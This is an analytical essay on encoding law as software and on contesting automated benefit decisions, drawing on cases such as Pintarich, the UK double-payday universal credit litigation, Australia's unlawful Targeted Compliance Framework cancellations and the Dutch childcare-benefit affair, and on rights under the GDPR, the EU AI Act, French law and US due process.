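In Ana's case, a judge can ask what parliament meant by "monthly income", whether the rest of the Act helps and what the grant was for. If parliament had instead enacted a line of code that adds up all wages received between the first and last day of the month, the judge would have little left to interpret. Few members of parliament could have read that line when they voted on it, so whoever wrote the code, most likely somebody working for the government, would really have decided the rule.

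There are arguments for giving code the force of law. Statutes already contain formulas, and nobody thinks that expressing a tax rate as arithmetic takes power from the courts. Enacted code would also give people a definite answer. *CSIRO wants our laws turned into computer code*, an article in The Conversation opposing a proposal from Australia's national science agency, admits that most people cannot understand most legislation and that many cannot afford to protect their rights in court, but it still calls the proposal dangerous. A court can use the words around a formula in a statute to interpret it, whereas a statute written entirely in code would have to supply its own context. A person who struggles with legal English is also unlikely to find Prolog easier.

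The New Zealand authors did not object to encoding law as such. They thought computational models could improve services and access to justice, as long as the models stayed subordinate to the written law. They also wanted the country's main planning statute redrafted with the Better Rules method.

They were more worried about code that gains legal force without anyone enacting it. A bill then before parliament would have set up a compulsory internet filter and let government agencies decide how the "electronic system" worked, before anyone had written the procedures for review and appeal. Other New Zealand laws already let agencies make decisions by automated system. The authors wanted parliament to say how to judge whether such a system is reasonably reliable, including how reliably it interprets the law. This matters because Ana's program was completely reliable in the engineering sense.

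Official interpretation can work without code, as it does in South Korea. The Ministry of Government Legislation issues dated opinions on what particular provisions mean. The administration generally follows these opinions, but they do not bind the courts. Public calculators such as Mes Aides should count as guidance, however accurate they are.

For someone like Ana, who has lost money because of the code, the choice is fairly easy. She would lose under enactment, but could argue from the statute under either of the other two options. The choice is harder when the person has gained from the code. Suppose an official calculator had told Ana that she qualified, and the office had paid her 60 a month for a year. An auditor then found that the code had left out a condition in the Act, and the office now wants the 720 back.

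| Status of the code | Ana is refused because of a misreading | Ana is paid because of a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted law | The refusal stands, since the code is the law | She keeps the 720, since the code is the law |
| Official interpretation | A court can reject the reading | The text prevails, and she needs some other rule to protect her |
| Guidance | A court can disregard the code | The same, and the office will point to its disclaimer |

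Giving the legal text priority over the code therefore protects citizens when the state's code is mistakenly harsh, but leaves them worse off when it is mistakenly generous.

### Relying on an official answer

An Australian taxpayer tested this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. An officer entered some details into a template system, which generated a letter in the tax office's name. Under its terms, the office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, described as including interest, if he paid by a set date. He paid on time, but the office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest.

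In 2018 the Full Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter was not a decision to release him from the interest. The majority thought a decision requires both a conclusion that a person reaches by some mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never concluded that he should be released from the interest. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law had to take account of how agencies now work, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it has plainly told someone.

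The majority's reasoning fits the facts well enough, since nobody in the tax office meant to make the offer, but it causes problems for automated decisions in general. If an output with no human conclusion behind it is not a decision, a person who receives a favourable one cannot hold the agency to it, and a person who receives a refusal may have nothing to appeal against. Australian social security law avoids the second problem by treating a decision made by an authorised computer program as the decision of the responsible official. That would give Ana something to appeal, but it would not let her keep the 720, because officials can correct their own decisions too.

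Tax law also contains the opposite model. An Australian taxpayer can describe an arrangement to the tax office and ask for a private ruling on how the law applies to it. If the taxpayer acts on the ruling, it binds the office, even if the office has misread the law. It does not bind the taxpayer, who can object if they think it too harsh and take the matter to a tribunal or court. New Zealand also has binding rulings, which protect people only if they carry out the arrangement they described.

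An official calculator could issue something similar. It would record the facts Ana entered, the version of the rules it used and the result, and the office would have to honour that result as long as her facts stayed the same. This would answer the liability question that the OECD's 2020 paper left open, and move the cost of a coding error from the claimant to the agency that made it.

The objection is that a mistake in a calculator could commit the state to thousands of wrong payments before anyone noticed, whereas officials write rulings one at a time, after somebody has thought about the case. A finance ministry that foresaw this might prefer to have no calculator. Disputes about the facts would also cause trouble. If Ana ticked "I live alone" and the office later disagreed because of her brother, it would say that the result had never covered her.

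A weaker promise might be easier to obtain. An Australian taxpayer who relies in good faith on the tax office's non-binding advice still has to pay the correct tax, but the law protects her from penalties and interest if the advice was wrong. A similar rule for benefits would let the office correct Ana's grant from the following month but let her keep what it had already paid. That seems fair, since she will have spent the grant on heating. It would cost the state more than waiving interest on a tax bill, because the 720 is the whole debt.

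### Deference to code without legal force

Even if a government declares that its code is not legally binding, everyone may follow it anyway. This risk looks small in the higher courts. Australian judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, ended the doctrine that had required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency's view can still persuade a court if its reasons are good. But a line of code that adds up the wages received in a month contains only a conclusion, so it gives a judge no reason to accept that reading of the law unless somebody has written the reasons beside it.

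Most disputes end long before they reach such a judge. An internal reviewer works for the agency, probably uses the same program, and would have to explain why one claimant should get a different result from everyone else with the same facts. A tribunal member with many cases to hear may not want to redo a calculation by hand. The housing officials who spoke to researchers in France already treated CNAF's software as the source of the payments, although no law gave it that status.

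*10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code* has a reasonable reply to such worries. Officials have always had to choose an interpretation, so rules as code need only be no worse than existing practice in this respect, as long as it is better in others. This answers the complaint that programmers choose badly, but it is less helpful to a reviewer who sees a figure on a screen with no sign that anyone chose an interpretation.

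How much reviewers defer to the code in practice is an open question. The encoding experiments measured how people and language models write code, but none tested how someone with the power to overrule the code responds to its answer. Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving one group of tribunal members Ana's file and the statute, giving a second group the same papers plus the official model's refusal, and comparing how often each group allowed her appeal.

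## Discretion: can a coded rule make an exception?

A tribunal would be interpreting the statute if it allowed Ana's appeal because "monthly income" means income earned in the month. An officer would be using discretion if they agreed that she was over the limit but paid her anyway because she couldn't afford to heat her flat. Under the heating-grant rule, the office "may waive" the limit in hardship, so paying and refusing can both be lawful. A court can replace the office's interpretation with its own, but when it reviews a discretionary decision, it usually checks only that the official made the choice properly.

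A program that never grants a waiver is harder to fault than one that gets the law wrong by misreading "income", because each refusal might be an outcome the law allows. The refusals would still be unlawful if nobody had considered whether to grant a waiver.

### The rule against fettering

Lawyers call this mistake fettering a discretion. The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board could give grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders at about £20 each. It got no grant for them and lost its case. The judges accepted that an agency with many applications needs a policy, and that the policy can be precise enough to look like a rule, as long as the agency will listen to anyone with something new to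 say.

An office may therefore program a policy, such as a waiver for everyone within 50 of the income limit, but it may not treat the code's result as final. Ana could insist that somebody consider her hardship, but not that they grant the waiver.

### From the front desk to the design team

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gave the standard account of what automation does to discretion. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and has plenty of room to decide. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case but mostly enters facts into a computer, which steers the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes the case from start to finish, and system analysts and software designers hold the real power. Bovens and Zouridis thought this had "virtually perfected" the way agencies carry out the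 law, but they also asked who controls the designers' discretion and how agencies can treat people fairly in difficult cases.

The designer of a coded rule decides for everyone in a category before any of them has applied, which is much closer to legislating than a clerk's decision about one person, made with that person's file open. If a case turns up that the designer did not foresee, there may be nobody left with the power to consider it.

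Parliament did not necessarily hold this power before automation. Schmidt and Scott (2021), in *Regulatory discretion*, point out that discretion itself transfers decisions from legislators to departments, agencies and front-line staff.

### Two wages in one month

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady in England, had a double pay month like Ana's. She earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. She claimed universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, on 31 August 2017, so her monthly assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. In 2018, 30 June was a Saturday, so her June wage arrived on Friday 29 June, in the same assessment period as her wage of 31 May. The next period had no wage in it.

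The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) sets out the rule. A parent in her position could earn £192 a month, known as the work allowance, before her benefit fell. Above that, she lost 63 pence for every pound:

```
award = maximum award - 0.63 x (earnings - 192)
        (no deduction if earnings are below 192)
```

With her maximum award rounded to £950, the formula gives these results:

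| Wages in the assessment period | Earnings counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Over two months with one payday each, Johnson would receive £1,547.20 in benefit. If both paydays fell in the first month and none in the second, she would receive £1,426.24. The difference of £120.96 is 63 per cent of one work allowance, which she could not use in the month without a payday and could not carry over. A claimant with her dates lost four allowances in 2018, or about £484. Johnson put her yearly loss at £500.

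A lower court had interpreted the regulations in her favour. They say that the calculation must be "based on" the amounts received in a period, and the judges thought this left room to adjust for a wage that belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed, somewhat reluctantly. It held that the regulations were written to avoid such questions, so that a computer could calculate the award without an officer's judgement. Officials could correct inaccurate data from an employer, but her employer's data was accurate.

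The law had never given staff the power to move a wage, so the software took no discretion away from them. An officer applying the same regulations by hand would have had to reach the same figure. The drafters left out that power partly because they were writing rules for a computer to apply, and the court then used that aim to interpret their wording.

The discretion belonged to the minister who made the regulations. In January 2012 the welfare minister suggested letting people with monthly wages align their assessment periods with their paydays, but the department dropped the idea after further work. The court found no evidence in the papers that anyone had told ministers about wages arriving early. This fits Bovens and Zouridis's account well, since the choice that cost Johnson her £484 came from policy workshops held more than five years before she claimed.

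The court then decided that no reasonable minister could have left the problem unsolved, which is very hard for a claimant to prove. Lady Justice Rose accepted that a benefits system needs bright lines, such as a minimum age of 18, and that some people will fall just on the wrong side. But this problem was predictable from the calendar years ahead. It affected possibly 85,000 claimants, who could do little to avoid it, and it worked against the benefit's own aim of encouraging work. Another claimant in the case, Claire Woods, had refused a promotion because of it.

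The government's main defence was the cost of changing the software. One witness estimated that a new calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and another spoke of hundreds of millions. Correcting a case by hand would take an officer an hour and a half, or 127,500 hours in total if all 85,000 claimants needed it once. Rose noted that the department had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's commentary on the case, takes its title from that phrase. Rose could not accept that it was impossible to program the system to detect a payday at the end of an assessment period.

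In November 2020 the government changed the regulations so that the department could count one of the two wages in a different period. A coded rule can make this kind of exception because somebody has described the type of case in advance.

People with a slightly different problem still had to bring their own challenge. In the Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), the claimant's employer paid her every four weeks. A cap on total benefits did not apply to anyone whose monthly earnings reached the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which was £604 in 2020. Four weeks of exactly those hours brought in £558. Somebody could work the required hours all year and still fall short in eleven of twelve assessment periods, but this time the court accepted the fixed threshold.

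Even claimants with the same problem as Johnson did not benefit automatically from the Johnson ruling. One claimant appealed against four decisions from 2020 that had set her universal credit at £0.00, two of which were made after the ruling. According to a summary by the Upper Tribunal (2023), the first tribunal found that the ruling could not help someone in her position. The Upper Tribunal set all four decisions aside as unlawful in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* and told the department to decide them again.

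### When "must" became "may"

Australia's parliament gave officials discretion, but the software operated as if they had none. People on unemployment payments must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, they receive demerits for tasks they miss without a valid reason. Those with enough demerits enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure leads to cancellation of their payments and at least four weeks without income.

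The law originally said that the government "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. For a third failure, the position was now this:

```
law before 8 April 2022:   no reasonable excuse -> must cancel
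law from 8 April 2022:     no reasonable excuse -> may cancel
software, before and after: no reasonable excuse -> cancel
```

An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, reviewed each case and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the officer recorded the failure and the system cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the system constrained the officers, but also that they never considered whether cancellation was appropriate. Nobody had told them about this new question, so their review did not protect the people whose payments were at risk.

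The employment department, DEWR, believed the amendment only supported its existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia queried the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet about it, but within about a month it had accepted that nothing needed to change. Later quality checks were unlikely to catch the error because both agencies assumed the automated step was lawful.

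Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising on another matter. DEWR had draft legal advice by March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July, and it told the Ombudsman only in November. By the time of the pause, it had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people, some of them more than once.

Here the code did take away a discretion that the law gave. All 985 cancellations were unlawful, including those that a careful officer would have made anyway. DEWR's compensation scheme gives a rough idea of how many people the discretion should have protected. The department decided to pay only those it judged would have kept their income if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that by 1 December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation for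 651 of the 964, or about two-thirds, at an average of about A$1,438 each. The Ombudsman thought the scheme unfair, partly because people who disputed the result had to find evidence from years earlier to correct the government's mistake.

The department has since paused other penalties as well. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), Duggan, the head of DEWR, promised that cancellations under the 2022 discretion would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, with people involved in key decisions. He expected this in early 2027. *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (The Point, 2026) puts the funding for repairs at A$44 million, most of it for human decision-makers.

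On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted another kind of cancellation, for people who fail to get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that the government has illegally cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* (October 2025) had argued that many people who lost payments under the four-week rule may not have suffered, since a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. Their later employment is relevant to how much compensation they should get, but it doesn't make the cancellations lawful. The 2022 amendment also required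 DEWR to adopt digital protections for job seekers, which were still in draft in late October 2026.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an advance towards childcare, and the parents pay the rest. For years, if parents could not prove they had paid their full share, it made them return the whole benefit. The affair ruined tens of thousands of families and led the government to resign in January 2021.

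Suppose a year's childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90 per cent, and a parent pays only €600 of her €1,000 share. Together, the benefit and her payment cover €9,600. A proportional benefit would be 90 per cent of that, or €8,640, so she would have to repay €360. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she had to repay the full €9,000.

The benefits statute required parents to repay the full amount being reclaimed, and Parliament added a hardship clause only in 2020. But the statute did not plainly require the tax authority to withdraw the whole benefit over a €400 shortfall. The authority interpreted it that way, and the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld that interpretation for years. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position, ruling that parents who had paid part of the cost could keep part of the benefit and that the authority had to weigh the consequences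 for a family before reclaiming everything.

It is therefore hard to say whether the law had given officials a discretion. Until that day, the country's highest administrative court did not accept that an official could spare a family, but afterwards she could do so under the same statute. Interpretation and discretion differ, but a court has to interpret a statute to decide whether it gives officials a discretion.

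Officials also chose to stop payments to whole groups of a childminding agency's customers when they suspected the agency of fraud, and to refuse ordinary repayment plans to parents they classed as grossly negligent. Software had a narrower role. From 2013 a risk model helped select which claims staff would check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020. The model made some families much more likely to be investigated, but the requirement to repay in full did not come from the model and would have been just as ruinous for a family that a clerk had picked at random.

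### Do consistent rules protect people better?

The Dutch officials had some discretion and used it harshly, which is a good reason to be wary of giving officials more. Schmidt and Scott warn that officials with discretion may not apply norms of fairness and equality uniformly. Waddington has the same worry about officials who assess each family individually.

Evidence from Australia supports this too. Private companies under government contract make many of the early decisions about job seekers, including whether somebody had a valid reason for missing an appointment. The Ombudsman found that officials overturned these human decisions at a high rate, and that large numbers of job seekers were not capable of doing what their plans required.

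First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, but on average only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. The automated step cannot have caused that gap, because it cancelled the payment of everyone whose third failure an officer had recorded. The gap must have arisen earlier, in the companies' decisions, in the officers' views of what counts as an excuse, or in circumstances that make appointments harder to keep, and the automated step then passed it on. An officer with discretion at that step might have noticed the gap and reduced it, or might have made it worse.

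In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and early 2017. They suggest that using technology to influence or replace officials' judgement can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services but weaken professional and relational ones.

But applying the same rule to everyone doesn't always treat them equally. Claire Woods's sister also claimed universal credit, but her assessment periods began on the 15th, so she never received two wage payments in one period. The program applied the same rule to both women, but only Woods lost money, because of the day she had applied.

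The case for consistency is strongest where a problem is common and easy to describe. If officers had dealt with 85,000 double paydays one at a time, some claimants would have got their money back while others with identical payslips would not. A coded exception is cheaper and fairer in such cases. The Australian cancellations, by contrast, averaged fewer than 40 a month, each cost somebody at least four weeks' income, and an officer already had the file open to decide whether there was an excuse. Asking that officer one more question would have added very little work, and under British Oxygen the department could have issued a policy on how to answer it.

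## Contestability: what a person needs and what the law guarantees

The government unlawfully cancelled payments to 964 Australians, each of whom had a right to ask for a review. To use that right well, they would have had to spot a legal point that the department's lawyers had missed.

Contestability is a practical ability, so a right that people can't use does not count, and neither does a complaints procedure that never changes anything. Claimants don't have to win, though. If an office hears Ana properly, with a real possibility of changing its decision, and then correctly refuses her, the decision was contestable.

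### Transparency, explanation and oversight

Transparency lets people see how a system works, but it does not always help them contest the result. CNAF published Cristal's COBOL code, and tenants could do nothing with it. A tribunal can also overturn the result of a program that nobody outside the agency has seen, by recalculating the grant from the statute. Secrecy makes a challenge harder to prepare, but a strong tribunal can partly make up for that.

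An explanation covers one result for one person. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) distinguishes explanations that describe a decision from those that justify it, and argues that only a justification fully supports a challenge. "Your March income was 2,800 and the limit is 1,500" describes Ana's refusal. To justify it, the office would have to add that it counts wages when they reach the bank, and name the provision that allows this. Ana could then dispute what that provision means.

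Human oversight puts a person in the process at a point the agency chooses. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human is not enough, and the Australian case supports this, since officers reviewed each file without considering whether to cancel. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) criticizes mandatory human oversight for a different reason. She points to evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including public administration, and finds it puzzling that lawmakers respond by requiring a human in the loop.

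That is a fair objection to making an officer check every heating grant, but it is weaker against contestability, because a claimant who objects singles out her own case for review and has information the program lacks. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, raises a related worry that human review could be far too much work for any team. But if one faulty line of code produced thousands of objections, one correction could resolve most of them.

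### Four kinds of dispute

Ana could quarrel with the office about four different things.

| What she disputes | Example | Useful evidence | What changes if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Her employer entered one wage twice by mistake | A bank statement | Her record |
| The application of the rule | An officer decides that a brother who stays three nights a week lives with her | Where he pays rent and keeps his things | The decision in her case |
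| The encoding | The program counts wages when received | The statute, with the code or a decision trace | The program, for everyone paid twice in a month |
| The rule itself | The grant excludes tenants who share a flat | The rule's effects, or a higher law it breaches | The statute or regulation |

The legal text determines whether a complaint is about the encoding or the rule. Ana can argue that the developers misread "monthly income", but Danielle Johnson could win only by challenging the universal credit regulations themselves, because they did require both her wage payments to count in one month.

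A claimant often can't tell which kind of dispute she has. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law scholar Danielle Citron imagines a woman in Colorado who is staying temporarily with her sister and applies for food stamps. Federal law counts such a person as homeless if the stay lasts no more than 90 days. A caseworker enters her details, the state's computer system classifies her as not homeless, and the caseworker adopts the result.

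Citron gives three possible causes. The caseworker may have misunderstood the woman's stay with her sister. The programmers may have wrongly excluded anyone staying with relatives. Or the refusal may have depended on whether the woman was a "beggar". The real Colorado system prompted caseworkers for this information, although neither federal nor state policy called for it. Using it to decide her case would create a new rule that no lawmaker had approved. All three causes would produce the same refusal, but the woman would need different evidence to contest each one.

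### What a challenger needs

To contest a decision, a person must first know that it was made. A refusal usually comes with a letter, but the EDPS points out that people may not know a computer decided their case. Citron found that systems in California and Texas had ended people's benefits without warning them.

Ana also needs reasons specific enough to dispute. In 1988, a US appeals court found in *Cosby v. Ward* that computer-generated notices were inadequate because they did not tell claimants that they had not met a rule of thumb. Ana's letter has the same fault, since it leaves out the rule about pay dates.

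Evidence is easiest to get in a dispute about facts, where Ana can use her own payslips. In a dispute about how the law was encoded, the agency holds the evidence, if there is any. The Colorado and Texas systems did not record the facts and law behind each of the smaller decisions that made up a result, so even a willing official could not have reconstructed how the result was reached.

Lawyers' accounts of appeal rights tend to understate how much time and help matter. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites Myers West's survey of people whose posts social media companies had removed, in which 245 chose not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect an answer. Deadlines are a particular problem in disputes over how a rule was encoded. A British claimant normally has one month to ask for a benefit decision to be reconsidered, but she may not learn that the program is at fault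 until an adviser has seen the same odd refusal several times. Marco Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that designers should plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life. His minimum standard would let third parties as well as users seek human intervention, so an advice charity could raise the pattern of refusals itself.

Whoever hears the challenge must be free to depart from the code. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), suggests looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A reviewer with full authority can still assume the computer is right, a tendency called automation bias. Citron points out that courts generally disqualify a hearing officer for a personal connection with a party, but not for trusting computers too much. The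 usual guarantee of an impartial decision-maker therefore doesn't protect Ana from a reviewer's automation bias.

Finally, the remedy has to come in time to be useful. A heating grant for January does little good in June unless the tenant could borrow the money in the meantime. If the dispute is about how the law was encoded, the remedy should also correct the program.

A challenge can fail if any one of these is missing, and laws differ in how much they spell out. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies contestation rights by two distinctions. The first is whether the law sets out a precise procedure in advance or states a general standard and leaves the details to be worked out later. The second is whether the law creates only a procedure or also says what counts as a good ground for winning.

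One case study, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, shows how much protection a detailed law can give. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error. Few benefit claimants have rights this clear, although they usually have more to lose than someone disputing a restaurant bill.

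### The European right to contest

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contains the best-known right to contest a computer's decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies regardless of the technique used, so it covers the hand-written program that refused Ana as well as any statistical model.

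The GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them. In contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to give one's point of view, and a right to contest the decision. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest must mean more than human intervention or a general objection to the outcome, since there would otherwise have been little reason to list it separately.

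Benefits offices usually rely on a law that authorises automated decisions, and the GDPR requires only that this law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's preamble suggests the same list of rights, but it isn't binding. A bank customer therefore has a right to contest directly under the GDPR, while a benefit claimant depends on her own country's law. Most claimants in Europe do have a right of appeal, under administrative law that is older than the GDPR.

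Almada identified two weaknesses in the right to human intervention. It was unclear whether the right covered only decisions with no human involvement or also those that a computer effectively shapes. People might also lack the information they needed to use it. The EU's Court of Justice has since partly addressed both weaknesses.

In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The lender made the final decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a government agency might not avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign whatever the program returns. However, the ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, and a court might treat an officer and a program in the same office differently.

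In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, again because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company that claimed the information was a trade secret had to show it to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

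This right to an explanation also applies where a law authorises the automated decision, so it could help Ana. How much it helped would depend on which fact the office chose to vary. "Had your wage arrived on 28 February, you would have received the grant" would show her the rule about pay dates. "With an income below 1,500, you would have received the grant" would also be correct, but useless to her. An office could give the useless explanation in good faith, because its staff may not have realised that the pay date mattered.

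Article 22 has not changed as of December 2026. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU technology law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

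The member states settled their position in October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February. Negotiations on a final text can then begin. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the member states also want to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for personal data. This could matter more to claimants than the wording of Article 22, because people often use requests for personal data to get evidence. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, points out that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights at work.

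### Whether hand-written rules count as AI

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right seems well suited to benefit claimants, because high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

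But the software has to be AI, which the Act defines as a system that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The exclusion describes Ana's program almost exactly, so she would probably get nothing from Article 86. A statistical model like CNAF's fraud score is much more likely to be covered.

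The boundary is unclear because the same preamble includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from encoded knowledge. The British Nationality Act program, which searched backwards through its rules for a proof, might qualify under that wording, while a COBOL program that applied the same rules in a fixed order might not. Two applicants refused under identical rules could then have different rights only because their offices had bought different software.

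An applicant can also be left without a right to an explanation under either law. Suppose a hand-written program calculates a grant and an officer genuinely checks the file before signing the refusal. The GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply because the decision is not solely automated, and Article 86 does not apply because the program isn't AI. The applicant has to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons under her country's law.

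Anyone who invoked Article 86 today would probably also face a dispute over whether it applies yet. The part of the omnibus that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, and it postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as benefits until December 2027. These include the duty to tell people when an organisation is using a high-risk system on them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which began to apply in August 2026, but it covers only systems that the postponed chapter classifies as high-risk.

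### French rules on algorithmic decisions

France regulates the use of algorithms in individual administrative decisions, whether or not they are AI. Under a 2016 law, an agency must state on the decision that it used an algorithm. If the person asks, the agency must explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data used and their sources, the parameters and weightings applied to the person's case, and the operations the algorithm carried out. Larger agencies must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms. There are exceptions, such as for official secrets.

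A 2018 law then allowed agencies to make more decisions by algorithm alone, subject to conditions. The agency must understand its system well enough to explain clearly and in detail how the system treated the person. If the person asks the agency to reconsider, it can't decide that request by algorithm alone.

The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, upheld these provisions on 12 June 2018 and spelled out their limits. An agency can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

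As written, this law is the most useful one for someone with Ana's problem. The list of operations would have to include adding up the wages received in March, and a reviewer could not simply rerun the program. The law may be less useful in practice. Researchers found that even the ministries supervising CNAF could not inspect Cristal's code, so it is doubtful that many tenants could get a detailed explanation of a payment. An official could also look at the result on the screen and agree with it, which would formally satisfy the ban on deciding reviews by algorithm alone.

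### The American right to a hearing

In the United States, the right to challenge a benefits decision comes mainly from the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and can present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must base the decision on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and give reasons for it.

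*Goldberg* provides nearly everything a challenger needs, including a timely remedy, because payments continue until the hearing. It does not provide a free lawyer, and it concerned people already receiving benefits. An applicant like Ana is in a weaker position, although Citron cites a 2004 appeals court ruling that protected Medicaid applicants.

Citron's main argument is that these hearings fail when the disputed point is inside a computer program, because the claimant would need an expert to read the code. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide whether to require an extra procedure by weighing the value of what the person could lose, the likely gain in accuracy, and the cost to the government. An expert costs far more than one person's food stamps, so a court would probably not require the government to provide one.

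This calculation was reasonable for ordinary hearings, Citron argues, because the government has to pay for each new hearing. Code is different, since an expert who finds a mistake lets the agency correct it for everyone. If the mistake affects n people:

```
a fuller hearing for each person:   benefit = n x amount at stake
                                    cost    = n x price of a hearing

one expert reading of the code:     benefit = n x amount at stake
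                                    cost    = price of one reading
```

Suppose an expert charges 20,000 to examine the heating-grant program, and a fault in its income line costs 1,000 tenants one monthly payment of 60 each. The office would be spending 20,000 to save Ana 60, but the same examination would correct refusals worth 60,000 across all the tenants. Even if the expert had only an even chance of finding the fault, the expected benefit would be 30,000, which is more than the fee.

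The argument is sound, but it needs a value for n, which nobody knows until someone has looked at the code. It also assumes the agency will correct the program and not just pay the person who complained. Susan Landau and colleagues similarly argue in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* that one challenge can uncover systemic errors and save the government money in the long run.

### Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand

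Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant automated decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

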